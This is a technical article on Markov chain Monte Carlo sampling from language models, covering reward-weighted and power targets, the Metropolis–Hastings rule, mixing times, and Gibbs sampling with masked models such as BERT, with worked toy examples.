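# Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain sampling over language model outputs

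## Sampling text from a distribution that can only be scored

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Drawing one token after another from those probabilities produces a text, which is enough for most purposes. Some purposes call for texts from a different distribution, such as one that includes only valid JSON or one that weights texts by how highly a second program rates them. Computing the weight of a given text under such a distribution usually takes little computation, but drawing a text from it usually takes much more.

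Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a family of methods for sampling from a distribution that can only be scored. Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues published the first version in 1953, for a problem in physics, and W. K. Hastings generalised it in 1970. Applied to language, an MCMC sampler starts from some text, proposes a random change, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that compares weights. After enough repetitions, the current text is very nearly a draw from the target distribution. The number of repetitions needed depends on the problem and can seldom be worked out from theory, so practitioners run checks on the sampler's output, called convergence diagnostics.

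### From next tokens to whole texts

A text x with tokens x₁, …, xₙ has probability

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) · p(end | x₁, …, xₙ)

where "end" is a special token that stops the text. The last factor matters. Without it, as the definitions in *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) make clear, the product is the probability that a text begins with x, not the probability that the whole text is x. Generating from left to right draws exactly from p. Scoring a finished text is quicker still, because a single pass of the model yields all the factors at once.

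A toy model with eleven possible texts keeps the arithmetic simple. Its first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Ten tokens can follow A, each with probability 0.1. Only one token can follow B, and that token never follows A. So there are ten texts with probability 0.06 each and one text with probability 0.4.

### Three targets

The base model is the model that supplies p, and the target, π, is the distribution to be sampled. In each case below, the target has the form π(x) = s(x)/Z, where the score s(x) is easy to compute for any given text x and the normalising constant Z is the sum of s over all possible texts.

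For a hard constraint, s(x) = p(x) if the text satisfies the constraint and 0 otherwise. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes rejection sampling as the simplest exact method. It draws from the base model and discards any text that violates the constraint, which can take many draws. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, for test scripts for the SQLite database engine, and 2 of 500 texts satisfied the required grammar. For a constraint, Z is the probability that an unconstrained draw is valid, so the estimate from these counts is about 0.004, or about 250 draws for each usable text.

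Most deployed systems therefore use masking. At each step they set to zero the probability of any token after which no valid text remains, and rescale the rest. The output is valid unless generation hits the length limit first, but valid texts appear with the wrong frequencies. Suppose that in the toy model a constraint allows B's text and just one of the ten texts that begin with A. The target gives B a probability of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 0.87. Under masking, B keeps its original 0.4, because A and B can both begin a valid text and so neither is masked. Masking doesn't account for the nine-tenths of A's probability that leads to invalid texts.

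A reward-weighted distribution gives each text x the score s(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β), where p(x) is the base model's probability of x, r(x) is a reward, typically the output of a second model trained on human preferences, and β is a positive number. Raising a text's reward by β multiplies its score by e, about 2.7. A large β leaves the base model's distribution nearly unchanged, while a small β concentrates probability on the highest-reward texts.

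This target came from work on training rather than sampling. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that π is the exact optimum of the usual objective for fine-tuning on human feedback, expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the texts with the highest reward, often a single one. They interpret the base model as a prior, the reward as evidence, and π as the posterior. More recent work on aligning a model at the time of use, such as *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026), aims to sample directly from the same distribution, which that paper calls an "exponential tilt" of the base model.

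Korbak and colleagues also separated choosing a target distribution from approximating it, a distinction that is easy to overlook in practice. Either step can fail on its own. If the target is built on a bad reward, a sampler that has converged to it perfectly will still return bad texts, and convergence diagnostics will not detect the problem. Some popular methods have no fixed target. In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) point out that best-of-n sampling, which draws n texts and keeps the one with the highest reward, drifts further from the base model as n grows, whereas extra steps of a Markov chain refine the approximation to one unchanging distribution.

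The **power distribution** has s(x) = p(x)^α with α > 1, which makes likely texts even more likely. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) proposed it as a target for mathematics, coding and science questions, arguing that reinforcement learning may mostly sharpen the base model's existing distribution.

It is tempting to confuse this with lowering the temperature, a standard setting that raises each next-token probability to a power and rescales at every step. Temperature 1/2 squares the probabilities, and so does α = 2, but the results differ. In the toy model, squaring whole texts gives

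- texts beginning with A: 10 × 0.06² = 0.036
- the text beginning with B: 0.4² = 0.16

so Z = 0.196 and B has probability 0.16/0.196, about 0.82. Squaring token by token compares 0.6² = 0.36 with 0.4² = 0.16 at the first step, and B has probability 0.16/0.52, about 0.31. One procedure nearly always starts with B. The other starts with A more than two times in three.

The discrepancy comes from the rescaling. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes the token-by-token distribution as p(x)^α divided by the product of the rescaling constants at each token, which varies from text to text. Here the product is 0.52 × 0.1 = 0.052 for a text that begins with A and 0.52 × 1 = 0.52 for B's text, so each A text gets a tenfold advantage that it does not have under the power distribution. Karan and Du describe the same difference as a sum of powers versus a power of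 sums. The power distribution adds up the squared probabilities of all completions, whereas lowering the temperature squares their total. Compared with lowering the temperature, the power distribution therefore favors a token with one strong continuation over a token with many weak ones.

The gap can come arbitrarily close to complete disagreement. The toy model is a small case of a construction by Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) in *Reasoning with Sampling*, a follow-up to Karan and Du's paper with the same main title. If the base probability of B is lowered to 1/11 and 10,000 equally likely tokens can follow A, the power distribution gives B a probability of 0.99, while temperature 1/2 gives it 0.01. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) shows that the token-by-token procedure can, in principle, be repaired by multiplying each token's weight by a correction for its possible futures. In the toy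 model the correction is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 for A and 1 for B, which changes their weights from 0.36 and 0.16 to the correct 0.036 and 0.16. For real texts the correction is itself a sum over every possible continuation.

Such sums are why Z stays out of reach. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of length twenty. Z does at least exist for the power distribution: since p(x)^α is never larger than p(x) when α is at least 1, the sum cannot exceed 1. (With α below 1 it can be infinite, unless something caps the length.)

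No known efficient algorithm avoids the enumeration in general, even for constraints that look trivial. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) considers the requirement that a text end at exactly a given length. Its proof builds a model whose first m tokens are fair coin flips that assign true or false to the m variables of a logical formula. The text ends there if the assignment satisfies the formula, and otherwise runs one token longer. The total probability of the shorter texts is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^m. An algorithm that computed Z exactly could therefore be used to count the satisfying assignments, a problem for which computer scientists know no efficient algorithm and expect none. This is a worst-case result about a broad class of models, and it does not rule out good approximations. Some constraints are also easy to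 meet, such as fixing a text's opening words, which only requires starting generation from them.

### Markov chains and the acceptance rule

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state. Here, a state is a whole text, and K(x, y) is the probability of moving from text x to text y in one step. A distribution π is stationary for the chain if one step leaves it unchanged, meaning that the sum over all x of π(x)K(x, y) equals π(y) for every y.

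Besides having the target as its stationary distribution, a useful chain must be irreducible and aperiodic. Irreducible means that it can get from any text with positive target probability to any other in some number of steps. Aperiodic means that the possible numbers of steps for returning to a text have no common divisor above 1. A chain that alternated strictly between two groups of texts would be periodic, and its distribution would oscillate forever. On a finite set of texts, an irreducible and aperiodic chain has exactly one stationary distribution and converges to it from every start. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2024) calls a text sampler faithful when that limit is the intended target, and finds that several published samplers are not faithful.

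The usual way to make π stationary is to impose a stronger condition, detailed balance:

π(x)K(x, y) = π(y)K(y, x) for every pair x, y.

Under detailed balance, π(x)P(x, y) = π(y)P(y, x), where P(x, y) is the probability of moving from x to y. This means that at stationarity, as much probability flows from x to y as from y to x. Summing both sides over x gives Σₓ π(x)P(x, y) = π(y), because the probabilities of moving from y to each state, including y itself, add up to 1. This is the definition of π being a stationary distribution.

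The Metropolis–Hastings rule follows in a few lines. Let the sampler draw a candidate y from a proposal distribution q(y | x) and accept it with probability a(x, y). If it rejects the candidate, the chain stays at x and counts x again. For two different texts, detailed balance requires

π(x) q(y | x) a(x, y) = π(y) q(x | y) a(y, x).

So the ratio a(x, y)/a(y, x) must equal

ρ = [π(y) q(x | y)] / [π(x) q(y | x)].

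Neither acceptance probability can exceed 1, and needless rejections waste steps, so the best choice is to set the larger of the two to 1. That gives a(x, y) = min(1, ρ). Now write π(y) = s(y)/Z and π(x) = s(x)/Z. The same Z stands above and below the line and cancels:

a(x, y) = min(1, [s(y) q(x | y)] / [s(x) q(y | x)]).

We can compute the remaining terms in the formula if we can compute the proposal's probabilities. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use the cancellation of the normalizing constant for grammars, Faria and Smith for rewards, and Karan and Du for the power distribution. Because the rule only compares two texts at a time, it gives no information about how much probability lies in texts that the chain has not visited.

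In the toy model, if the target is the power distribution with α = 2 and each proposal is a fresh text from the base model, the acceptance probability simplifies to min(1, p(y)/p(x)). A chain at one of the A texts always accepts B's text, while a chain at B's text accepts any particular A text with probability 0.06/0.4 = 0.15. The chain therefore moves from A to B in one step with probability 0.4, and from B to A with probability 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. The long-run share of B is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.09), or 0.82, which matches its probability under the power distribution.

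Gibbs sampling is the special case in which every proposal is accepted. It picks one position and replaces the token there with a draw from the target's conditional distribution given all the other tokens. Write u for those other tokens, which x and y share, and xᵢ and yᵢ for the old and new token. Then π(x) = π(u)π(xᵢ | u) and π(y) = π(u)π(yᵢ | u), while the proposal probabilities are q(y | x) = π(yᵢ | u) and q(x | y) = π(xᵢ | u). Substituting these gives ρ = 1, provided that the conditionals used for the proposals are those of π. With a left-to-right language model, computing even one conditional exactly requires scoring the text again for every token in the vocabulary, which Du and colleagues regard as impractical.

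A sampler can accept every proposal and still move poorly. Suppose Gibbs sampling is run on the toy model, one token at a time, from a text that begins with A. None of the tokens that follow A can follow B, so resampling the first token always returns A, and resampling the second returns one of the ten tokens that can follow A. The chain accepts every proposal and has the right stationary distribution, but it is not irreducible because it can never reach B from A.

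The starting text is rarely a draw from the target distribution, so practitioners discard the first part of the run, called the burn-in, and treat the rest as approximate samples (Dai and Du, 2026, *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*). Deciding how much to discard requires some notion of distance from the target.

### Distance from the target, and how long it takes to close

The total variation distance between two distributions μ and π is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Equivalently, it is half the sum of |μ(x) − π(x)| over all texts. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no text in common. In the toy model, the distance between the power distribution and temperature 1/2 is about 0.51 (0.82 − 0.31), and the event "the text begins with B" attains it.

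The KL divergence from μ to π, written KL(μ‖π), is the average of log(μ(x)/π(x)) when x is drawn from μ. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and it depends on their order. The order matters little for the toy pair, where the divergence is 0.55 with the power distribution first and 0.62 with it second, but it can matter a great deal. Suppose that π has two modes (groups of texts with substantial probability, separated by texts that the sampler rarely visits), each with half the mass, and that μ is π restricted to one of them. Then KL(μ‖π) is log 2, about 0.69, which is a mild penalty for missing a mode, while KL(π‖μ) is infinite because μ gives no probability to half of π's mass. The total variation distance is 0.5. Dai and Du note that methods which fit an easy distribution to a hard one usually minimise the KL divergence with the easy one first, because the unknown log Z is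 then a constant that they can ignore, and that such fits tend to miss modes.

The mixing time for a tolerance ε is the smallest number of steps after which the chain's distribution is within total variation distance ε of the stationary distribution, whatever the starting text. In the Metropolis–Hastings example above, the two crossing probabilities add up to 0.49, so each step multiplies the error in B's share by 0.51. From the worst start, an A text, the distance after t steps is 0.82 × 0.51^t, which falls below 0.01 at the seventh step.

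Seven steps is a luxury of the toy. Consider instead the target with two modes of mass 1/2, and a chain that explores whichever mode it is in almost at once but crosses to the other with probability only 0.001 per step. Let P be the probability that the chain is in its starting mode. After one more step this becomes

0.999P + 0.001(1 − P),

so the excess P − 1/2 shrinks by a factor of 0.998 each time. It begins at 1/2, and it is also the total variation distance from the target. Setting 1/2 × 0.998^t = 0.01 gives t = log 50/0.002002, so the chain needs about 1,950 steps. Until it first crosses, nothing in its output would look amiss. It moves freely, accepts proposals at a healthy rate, and produces varied texts that all come from one half of the distribution.

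Conductance measures this kind of bottleneck. For any region of texts with at most half the target's mass, there is some probability that a stationary chain now in the region will be outside it after the next step. The conductance of the chain is the smallest such probability over all regions. It is 0.4 for the Metropolis–Hastings chain on the toy model and 0.001 for the chain with two modes. A chain with low conductance mixes slowly, however quickly it moves inside each region. Zhou and colleagues suggest that proofs by induction and proofs by contradiction may form such regions in mathematical text, since both can be likely but rewording one kind never turns it into the other.

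Nobody knows the conductance of a realistic sampler over a large language model. Karan and Du warn that mixing times can grow exponentially in high-dimensional spaces, and the space of long texts is very high-dimensional. Published runs are short by comparison. In their mathematics experiments, Zhou and colleagues took ten steps at each of sixteen successive text lengths, 160 in all. A chain with a 0.001 probability of leaving its first mode at each step would have an 85 per cent chance of still being there after 160 steps. Their sampler may well cross between modes far more often, but we cannot tell from the step count alone.

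### Limit, arrival and independence

Three questions about a sampler are easy to run together, and they need different evidence.

Whether the chain has the right limit is a property of the algorithm, which can be established by proof or by exact calculation on a space small enough to enumerate. Running the chain longer does not help. When Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues drew more and more masked samples for the SQLite task, the measured KL divergence from the target did not fall, because masked sampling converges to a different distribution. Comparing runs does not help either, since several runs of a sampler with the wrong limit will agree closely with one another.

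Whether a run has converged to its limiting distribution depends on the starting text and the number of steps as well as the algorithm. Even if a chain would eventually converge to the correct target, one that starts in one of two modes and stops after 200 steps has most likely sampled only that mode. R-hat, a ratio that compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, can help detect this problem, but chains that all start in the same mode can agree because they have all missed the other. In particle methods, which use a weighted population of partial texts instead of a single chain, the number of particles plays much the same role as the number of steps.

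A chain that needs no burn-in can still produce too few effectively independent draws. If the two-mode chain starts from an exact draw, it follows its limiting distribution from the first step, but successive texts still nearly always come from the same mode. For estimating how the probability divides between the modes, 10,000 steps are equivalent to about ten independent draws (their chain effective sample size), and the standard error on a true share of 0.5 is about 0.16. For a quantity that has the same distribution in both modes, the same 10,000 steps could be equivalent to thousands of draws. Faria and Smith see a milder form of this dependence in their sampler, which redraws the end of a text and keeps the beginning, so each text shares an opening with the one before it.

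## Resampling one word at a time with a masked language model

A left-to-right model needs a lot of computation to produce the conditional distributions used in Gibbs sampling, but a masked language model appears to produce each one in a single pass. A masked language model is trained to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the best-known example, and RoBERTa and ModernBERT are later models of the same type.

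The sampler starts from any text of n words (strictly, tokens). It picks one of the n positions at random, replaces the word there with a blank, draws a new word from the model's distribution for the blank, and repeats. Physicists call this kind of chain Glauber dynamics, after Roy Glauber's 1963 work on a model of magnetism. Wang and Cho (2019) applied the idea to BERT in *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, believing that its conditionals all came from one joint distribution over texts. Cho withdrew the claim in a follow-up blog post, *BERT has a Mouth and must Speak*, and conceded that there may be no such distribution.

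### A limit that nobody chose

The chain converges even if the model's conditional distributions are inconsistent with one another. A masked model gives every word in its vocabulary a positive probability at every blank, so n redraws can turn any text of n words into any other, which makes the chain irreducible. A redraw can also return the word that was just masked, which makes the chain aperiodic. Since the number of n-word texts is also finite, the chain has exactly one stationary distribution and converges to it from any starting text.

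The guarantee that the chain converges to the same distribution from any starting text requires every word to have positive probability, and common practice can give some words zero probability. Wang and Cho drew each new word from the 100 most likely candidates because that gave the most coherent text. Excluding the other words may make some texts unreachable from others, so the limiting distribution could depend on the starting text.

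*Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks Behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis–Hastings* (Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021) gives an example, small enough to solve by hand, of incompatible conditional distributions. A text has two words, each either a or b. Given the second word, the first matches it with probability 0.99. Given the first word, the second is equally likely to be a or b. No joint distribution has both of these conditionals, because if the second word is independent of the first, the first must also be independent of the second.

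The sampler's limit is still easy to find. A step that redraws the first word leaves the two words equal with probability 0.99, and a step that redraws the second leaves them equal with probability 0.5. Each kind of step happens half the time, so in the limit the words match with probability (0.99 + 0.5)/2 = 0.745, which agrees with neither conditional.

The order of updates also affects the limit. If the sampler always redraws the first word and then the second, and records the text after each pair of steps, the recorded words match half the time. If it redraws the second word first, they match 99 per cent of the time. The same two conditionals have now produced three different limits. The three would be the same if the conditionals were compatible, meaning that they all came from a single joint distribution.

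### The rectangle test

For a real model nobody can write down the limit, but one consequence of compatibility is easy to check. Take a text and two positions in it, with words A and B, and choose a replacement for each, A′ and B′. This gives four texts that are otherwise identical:

- x, with A and B
- y, with A′ and B
- w, with A and B′
- z, with A′ and B′

Two routes lead from x to z, one through y and one through w. Suppose that some joint distribution π has the model's conditionals. The texts x and y differ in a single word. Writing u for everything they share, π(x) = π(u)p(A | u) and π(y) = π(u)p(A′ | u), and therefore

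log π(y) − log π(x) = log p(A′ | u) − log p(A | u).

One pass of the model supplies the right-hand side. Call it ℓ(x→y), and define the same quantity for the other three sides of the rectangle. Adding up the two sides on the route through y gives log π(z) − log π(x), and so does adding up the two sides on the route through w. The difference

δ = [ℓ(x→y) + ℓ(y→z)] − [ℓ(x→w) + ℓ(w→z)]

must then be zero. A single rectangle where it is not zero proves that no joint distribution exists. In the two-word example, going from aa to bb by changing the first word first gives −log 99 + 0, and changing the second word first gives 0 + log 99, so δ is about −9.2.

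Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026) ran the test on five masked models in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*. For each model, they drew 300 random rectangles from passages of web text, taking the replacement words from the model's own 50 likeliest candidates. The average size of δ ran from 0.644 nats (natural-logarithm units) for BERT-base to 0.798 for BERT-large, with two sizes of RoBERTa and one of ModernBERT in between. At 0.644, the two routes give ratios of z's probability to x's that differ by a factor of e^0.644, or about 1.9. As a control, they tested GPT-2, a left-to-right model, and got exactly zero. This result mainly checks the code, since any model that gives each whole text one probability must produce zero.

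The gap also measures how badly detailed balance fails. The product of the four transition probabilities around a rectangle is e^|δ| times larger in one direction than in the other, so probability keeps circulating after the chain reaches its stationary distribution. Over longer rewrites, the gaps can add up or cancel. Two routes that replace the same 20 words in opposite orders have 190 rectangles between them, and the total gap between the routes is the signed sum of the gaps for those rectangles.

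In *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, Young, Chen and You (2023) trace the identity behind the test to a 1989 paper by the statisticians Barry Arnold and James Press. Young and colleagues applied the test to 7,431 sets of four word pairs and found average gaps of 0.836 for RoBERTa-base and 0.792 for RoBERTa-large. Sana and colleagues found 0.705 and 0.735 for the same two models. Young and colleagues' figures may be higher because they tested neighbouring words, and Sana and colleagues saw larger gaps wherever one word strongly affects the prediction of the other. The two studies rank the two sizes of RoBERTa in opposite orders, so they don't settle whether larger models are more consistent.

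Young and colleagues also explain why we should expect a masked model's conditional distributions not to fit any single joint distribution. With vocabulary size V, a joint distribution over texts of n words has Vⁿ − 1 free numbers, and a left-to-right model supplies exactly that many. A masked model supplies n(Vⁿ − Vⁿ⁻¹), which for a realistic vocabulary is nearly n times as many. Even in the two-word example, the masked model supplies four free numbers, while a joint distribution has only three.

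Sana and colleagues go further and call incompatibility an intrinsic artefact of the training objective. That seems too strong. A model that fitted its training text perfectly would have learned that text's true conditionals, which are compatible because they come from a real distribution. Incompatibility arises because the objective allows it and the model learns imperfectly. The size of δ also doesn't indicate how far the stationary distribution departs from the scores that people usually compute from these models, and Sana and colleagues did not measure this.

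### Choosing the target first

Goyal and colleagues instead fix a target distribution before sampling. They give each text an energy E(x), which is lower for better texts, and set π(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z. They try two energies, both computed by masking each position in turn. The normalised energy is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the original words. The raw energy is the same sum, but with the model's scores before their conversion to probabilities in place of the log-probabilities.

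The masked conditional now serves only as a proposal. If the sampler proposes to replace the word v by v′ in a text x whose other words are u, giving a new text x′, it accepts with probability

a(x, x′) = min(1, [exp(−E(x′)) · p(v | u)] / [exp(−E(x)) · p(v′ | u)]).

This is the Metropolis–Hastings rule, so the distribution defined by the energy is stationary whether or not the conditionals are compatible. With the normalised energy, exp(−E(x)) is the product of the model's probabilities for each word given the rest, and the factor for the changed position cancels against the proposal. The acceptance probability therefore depends only on how well the other n − 1 words fit around v′ compared with v.

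That comparison takes a lot of computation, because the model must run a separate pass for each of the other positions, with that position blanked out. An uncorrected step takes one pass, and a corrected step takes about n. One sweep over all the positions in a 40-word text therefore takes about 1,600 passes instead of 40.

Goyal and colleagues scored German–English translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale up to 100. The corrected sampler with the normalised energy scored 24.7 and the uncorrected one 9.0. But the corrected chains moved slowly. They accepted about 90 per cent of proposals, yet only 11 to 13 per cent of steps produced a new text, because most accepted proposals put back the word that was already there. In open-ended generation, 8 to 10 per cent of steps produced a new text. The acceptance rate alone therefore greatly overestimates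 how much such a sampler moves.

Sampling faithfully from the energy's distribution is useful only if that distribution is a good target, and there is reason to doubt that it is. Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023), in *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, show that the energy can distort conditionals that were already compatible. Suppose that a text has two words, each equally likely to be a or b, and that predicting either word from the other gives a match with probability 0.9. A joint distribution with these conditionals exists, and plain Gibbs sampling converges to it. The normalised energy multiplies the two conditionals, which counts the dependence between the words twice. Each matching pair scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and each mismatched pair 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so after rescaling the words match with probability 0.988 instead of 0.9.

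To see how much this matters in practice, Torroba Hennigen and Kim tested the methods on two blanks at a time, where exact calculation is possible. They scored each method by its perplexity on real text, a measure of surprise for which lower is better. For adjacent words in one dataset, BERT-base had a perplexity of 75 when it filled the two blanks independently. The normalised energy scored 126 and the raw energy 13,568. The joint distribution whose conditionals were closest to BERT's own did best, at 21.6. But each example took more than 28,000 passes of the model, and nobody knows how to extend the calculation to whole texts.

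Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) defend the uncorrected chain in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*. They argue theoretically that as a model's conditionals approach the true ones, the limiting distribution of the random-position chain approaches the distribution of the training text. This argument describes a model with ever more data and capacity, and the rectangle gaps show that real models' conditionals are still some distance from the true ones.

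Their measurements are stronger evidence. They drew 5,000 eleven-token sentences from each sampler and compared the word frequencies with those in BERT's training corpus. The rank correlation was 0.75 for the uncorrected chain and 0.48 for the corrected one. Human raters also scored the uncorrected chain's short sentences 15 points higher for naturalness on a 100-point scale.

This seems to contradict Goyal and colleagues, who found that the correction improved the text. Yamakoshi and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference: a source sentence in translation keeps the chain within a narrow range of texts, and their own chains ran for 50,000 sweeps while the translation chains ran for 33. In either case, the two samplers have different stationary distributions, and the disagreement is about which is preferable. Comparing samples with a corpus cannot show whether either chain has reached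 its stationary distribution.

Later work also chooses the target distribution in advance. Kathuria and Kumar (2026), in *Leveraging Pretrained Language Models as Energy Functions for Glauber Dynamics Text Diffusion*, build an energy function from pretrained masked or left-to-right models. The distribution it defines is the stationary distribution of the Markov chain their text generator is based on.

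### The same problem with general language models

Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, do this kind of sampling with ordinary left-to-right models instead of masked ones, and resample whole variables instead of words. To describe an imaginary cat, for example, they keep values for its breed, age, coat and hours of sleep. At each step they pick one variable, list the others in a random order in the prompt, and let the model complete the missing value.

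Every permitted value has positive probability, so this chain also has exactly one limit, and its conditionals need not be compatible either. Choi and colleagues show that the limit equals the distribution produced by generating all the variables once in a random order if the model's probabilities do not depend on the order of the variables in the prompt or on which variable comes last. They stress that real models generally violate this condition, and that cycling through the variables in a fixed order may lead to yet another limit. They defend the limit as a compromise among all the model's predictions for each variable, and argue that it reflects the model's knowledge better than a single pass does.

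Some of Choi and colleagues' results support that view. In one task, a model with 8 billion parameters judged whether proposed answers to school mathematics problems were correct, considering 64 answers together. Its accuracy was 0.79 with a single pass in random order and 0.89 with Gibbs sampling. But resampling cannot remove an error that the conditionals share. When they asked for random whole numbers from 0 to 99, Gibbs sampling from the base version of the model came much closer to a uniform distribution than separate requests did, although a bias persisted with the instruction-tuned version. They acknowledge setting the burn-in and the spacing between recorded samples by rule of thumb, without trace plots or R-hat. The accuracy figures therefore describe what the chains produced in the time allowed, which may differ from their limiting distribution.

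### How temperature affects mixing

A chain can converge quickly or slowly even if nobody specified its limit. Sana and colleagues study how this speed depends on the temperature τ, a number they divide the model's scores by before turning them into probabilities. At τ = 1 the trained model's probabilities are unchanged, and higher values make them more even. Each temperature has its own stationary distribution, so raising the temperature to make a chain mix faster also changes what it converges to.

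Their guarantee of fast mixing depends on how much words influence one another. Let c_ij be the largest total variation distance by which changing the word at position j, in any context, can shift the model's distribution at position i. Add up c_ij over all j to get the total influence on position i, and let α be the largest such total. If α is below 1, then the chain is within distance ε of its stationary distribution after at most

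n/(1 − α) · (log n + log(1/ε))

steps. For fixed α and ε, this grows as n log n.

The formula holds because two copies of the chain tend to become identical even when they start from different texts. Suppose both copies always update the same position and draw their new words so that they agree as often as possible (a coupling). Let d be the largest probability, over all positions, that the copies disagree at that position. When a step redraws position i, the new words disagree with probability at most αd. Each position has a 1/n chance of being chosen, so each step multiplies the bound on d by 1 − (1 − α)/n. After t steps the copies differ somewhere with probability at most n · exp(−(1 − α)t/n), and setting this equal to ε gives the formula. The published proof instead tracks the expected number of disagreements, which requires the total influence each position exerts. Here α is defined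 by the total influence each position receives, so this argument tracks the worst position and gets the same bound.

BERT must satisfy the condition at some sufficiently high temperature, since every choice becomes nearly uniform as τ increases, but by τ = 10 the output is already a jumble of unrelated words. Sana and colleagues estimated α from a sample of contexts around one 14-token sentence and got about 1.04 at τ = 10 and 0.94 at τ = 11. If α were truly 0.94, the formula would give about 1,700 steps for 14 tokens and ε = 0.01. But α is a maximum over all possible contexts, and a sample can miss the contexts where it is largest. The estimate at τ = 10 is therefore evidence that the condition fails there, while the estimate at τ = 11 shows only that α is at least about 0.94, which does not establish fast mixing.

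At lower temperatures, the evidence comes from experiments. In one set, Sana and colleagues started BERT chains from real passages and used a separate model to represent the meaning of each text as a vector. They then tracked the distance between the vectors for the current and starting texts. At τ = 1.4, the time to reach a fixed distance grew in proportion to n log n, which they take as agreement with the theorem.

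This is weak evidence of mixing, because a chain can move away from its starting text and get stuck somewhere else without reaching the stationary distribution. The n log n pattern also has a simpler explanation. A sampler that picks positions at random needs about n log n steps to pick every position at least once (72 steps on average for 20 words), so at a temperature that readily changes words, a text would lose its original wording in about that many steps whether or not the chain was mixing.

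Their coupling experiments are more informative. They started two RoBERTa chains from unrelated passages, coupled them as in the proof, and recorded when the two texts first became identical. The chains did not meet within 10,000 steps at low temperatures but met quickly at high ones. The transition occurred around τ = 1.5 to 2, and somewhat higher for longer texts. When two chains meet, their current text no longer depends on which passage they started from, at least for the starting texts tried. Failure to meet is harder to interpret, since a chain may mix well even when a particular coupling keeps its copies apart.

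Sana and colleagues call the changeover a phase transition, but it does not sharpen as texts get longer. "Gradual crossover" is a better description, and it does not identify a safe temperature. By contrast, *Glauber dynamics for the Mean-field Ising Model* (Levin, Luczak and Peres, 2007) analyses a standard model of magnetism whose mixing behaviour changes at a critical temperature. Above that temperature, the system's distance from stationarity falls from near 1 to near 0 within a window of order n steps, around a time proportional to n log n. At exactly the critical temperature, the mixing time is of order n^1.5, and below it mixing is exponentially slow.

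### Traps

The ordinary setting τ = 1 lies on the slow side of that crossover. Sana and colleagues ran 30 BERT chains for 10,000 steps each at this temperature and looked for stretches in which the meaning of the text hardly changed. They found 17 such traps, lasting 671 steps on average. The longest, a string of 15 full stops, lasted 4,950 steps.

In 4 of the 17 traps, every word was the one the model rated most probable given the others. One of these was the sentence "it has been used as the theme song for jesus christ superstar", which lasted 650 steps. In the other 13, the model rated a different word as more probable in at least one position, but the traps still lasted 150 to 1,200 steps because the surrounding words strongly constrained each choice. One chain spent more than 3,000 steps among variants of a stock sentence about population density. Yamakoshi and colleagues describe the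 same mechanism on a smaller scale. Once a chain contains "Papua New Guinea", any one of the three words is very unlikely to change while the other two remain.

The 17 traps took up about 11,400 of the 300,000 steps, or 4 per cent. Four of them occurred in one chain, so at least 16 of the 30 chains had none. Someone who ran a single chain could easily see no trap, or have one take up half the run. Mixing time is measured from the worst starting text, so even a trap that chains seldom enter makes it long.

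Yamakoshi and colleagues saw an unmodified chain repeat one sentence for 5,000 sweeps. To prevent this, they restarted the chain from an entirely blank text with probability 0.001 per sweep. The restarts broke up the repetition but also changed the stationary distribution. The new one is a mixture of the original chain's distributions at random times after a blank start, about 1,000 sweeps on average. It is close to the original stationary distribution only if the original chain mixes in well under 1,000 sweeps.

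Between traps, chains moved from topic to topic. Sana and colleagues started 50 chains from passages on health, sport, science, food and technology, and scored the text for political content every 200 steps. In 46 chains, the score rose at least once above 1/9, the value for a classifier with no preference among its nine topics. They present this as recurrent entry into a political region, but one reading above 1/9 out of some 50 per chain is weak evidence of recurrence, and they do not compare it with how often the chains visited other topics. At the final step, only the ten chains that began with food averaged above 1/9. Two of them accounted for most of that average of 0.174, and the other eight averaged about 0.05.

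To explain the traps, Sana and colleagues prove a lower bound on mixing time. Consider a region of texts that the chain can leave only by replacing a word that is the model's first choice, and suppose that every replacement leading out of the region scores at least Δ lower. Each such replacement has probability at most exp(−Δ/τ), and there are fewer than V of them at any position, so the chain leaves in one step with probability at most V · exp(−Δ/τ). That caps the conductance. If the region holds at most half of the stationary probability, the time to come within total variation distance 1/4 is at least

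exp(Δ/τ)/(4V).

For the string of full stops, Δ is 7.46 and V is about 30,000, which gives a lower bound of 0.014 steps on the mixing time, while the trap lasted 4,950. The bound is true but useless at this temperature, mostly because it allows for every word in the vocabulary being as likely a way out as the best one. The model's actual probabilities give a more helpful estimate. Each full stop had a probability of at least 0.997 given the others, so a step changed the text with probability at most 0.003, and the first change took at least 333 steps on average. The bound increases as the temperature falls. With the same Δ, it is about 25 steps at τ = 0.5 and about 75 million at τ = 0.25, provided that the region still holds no more than half of the probability.

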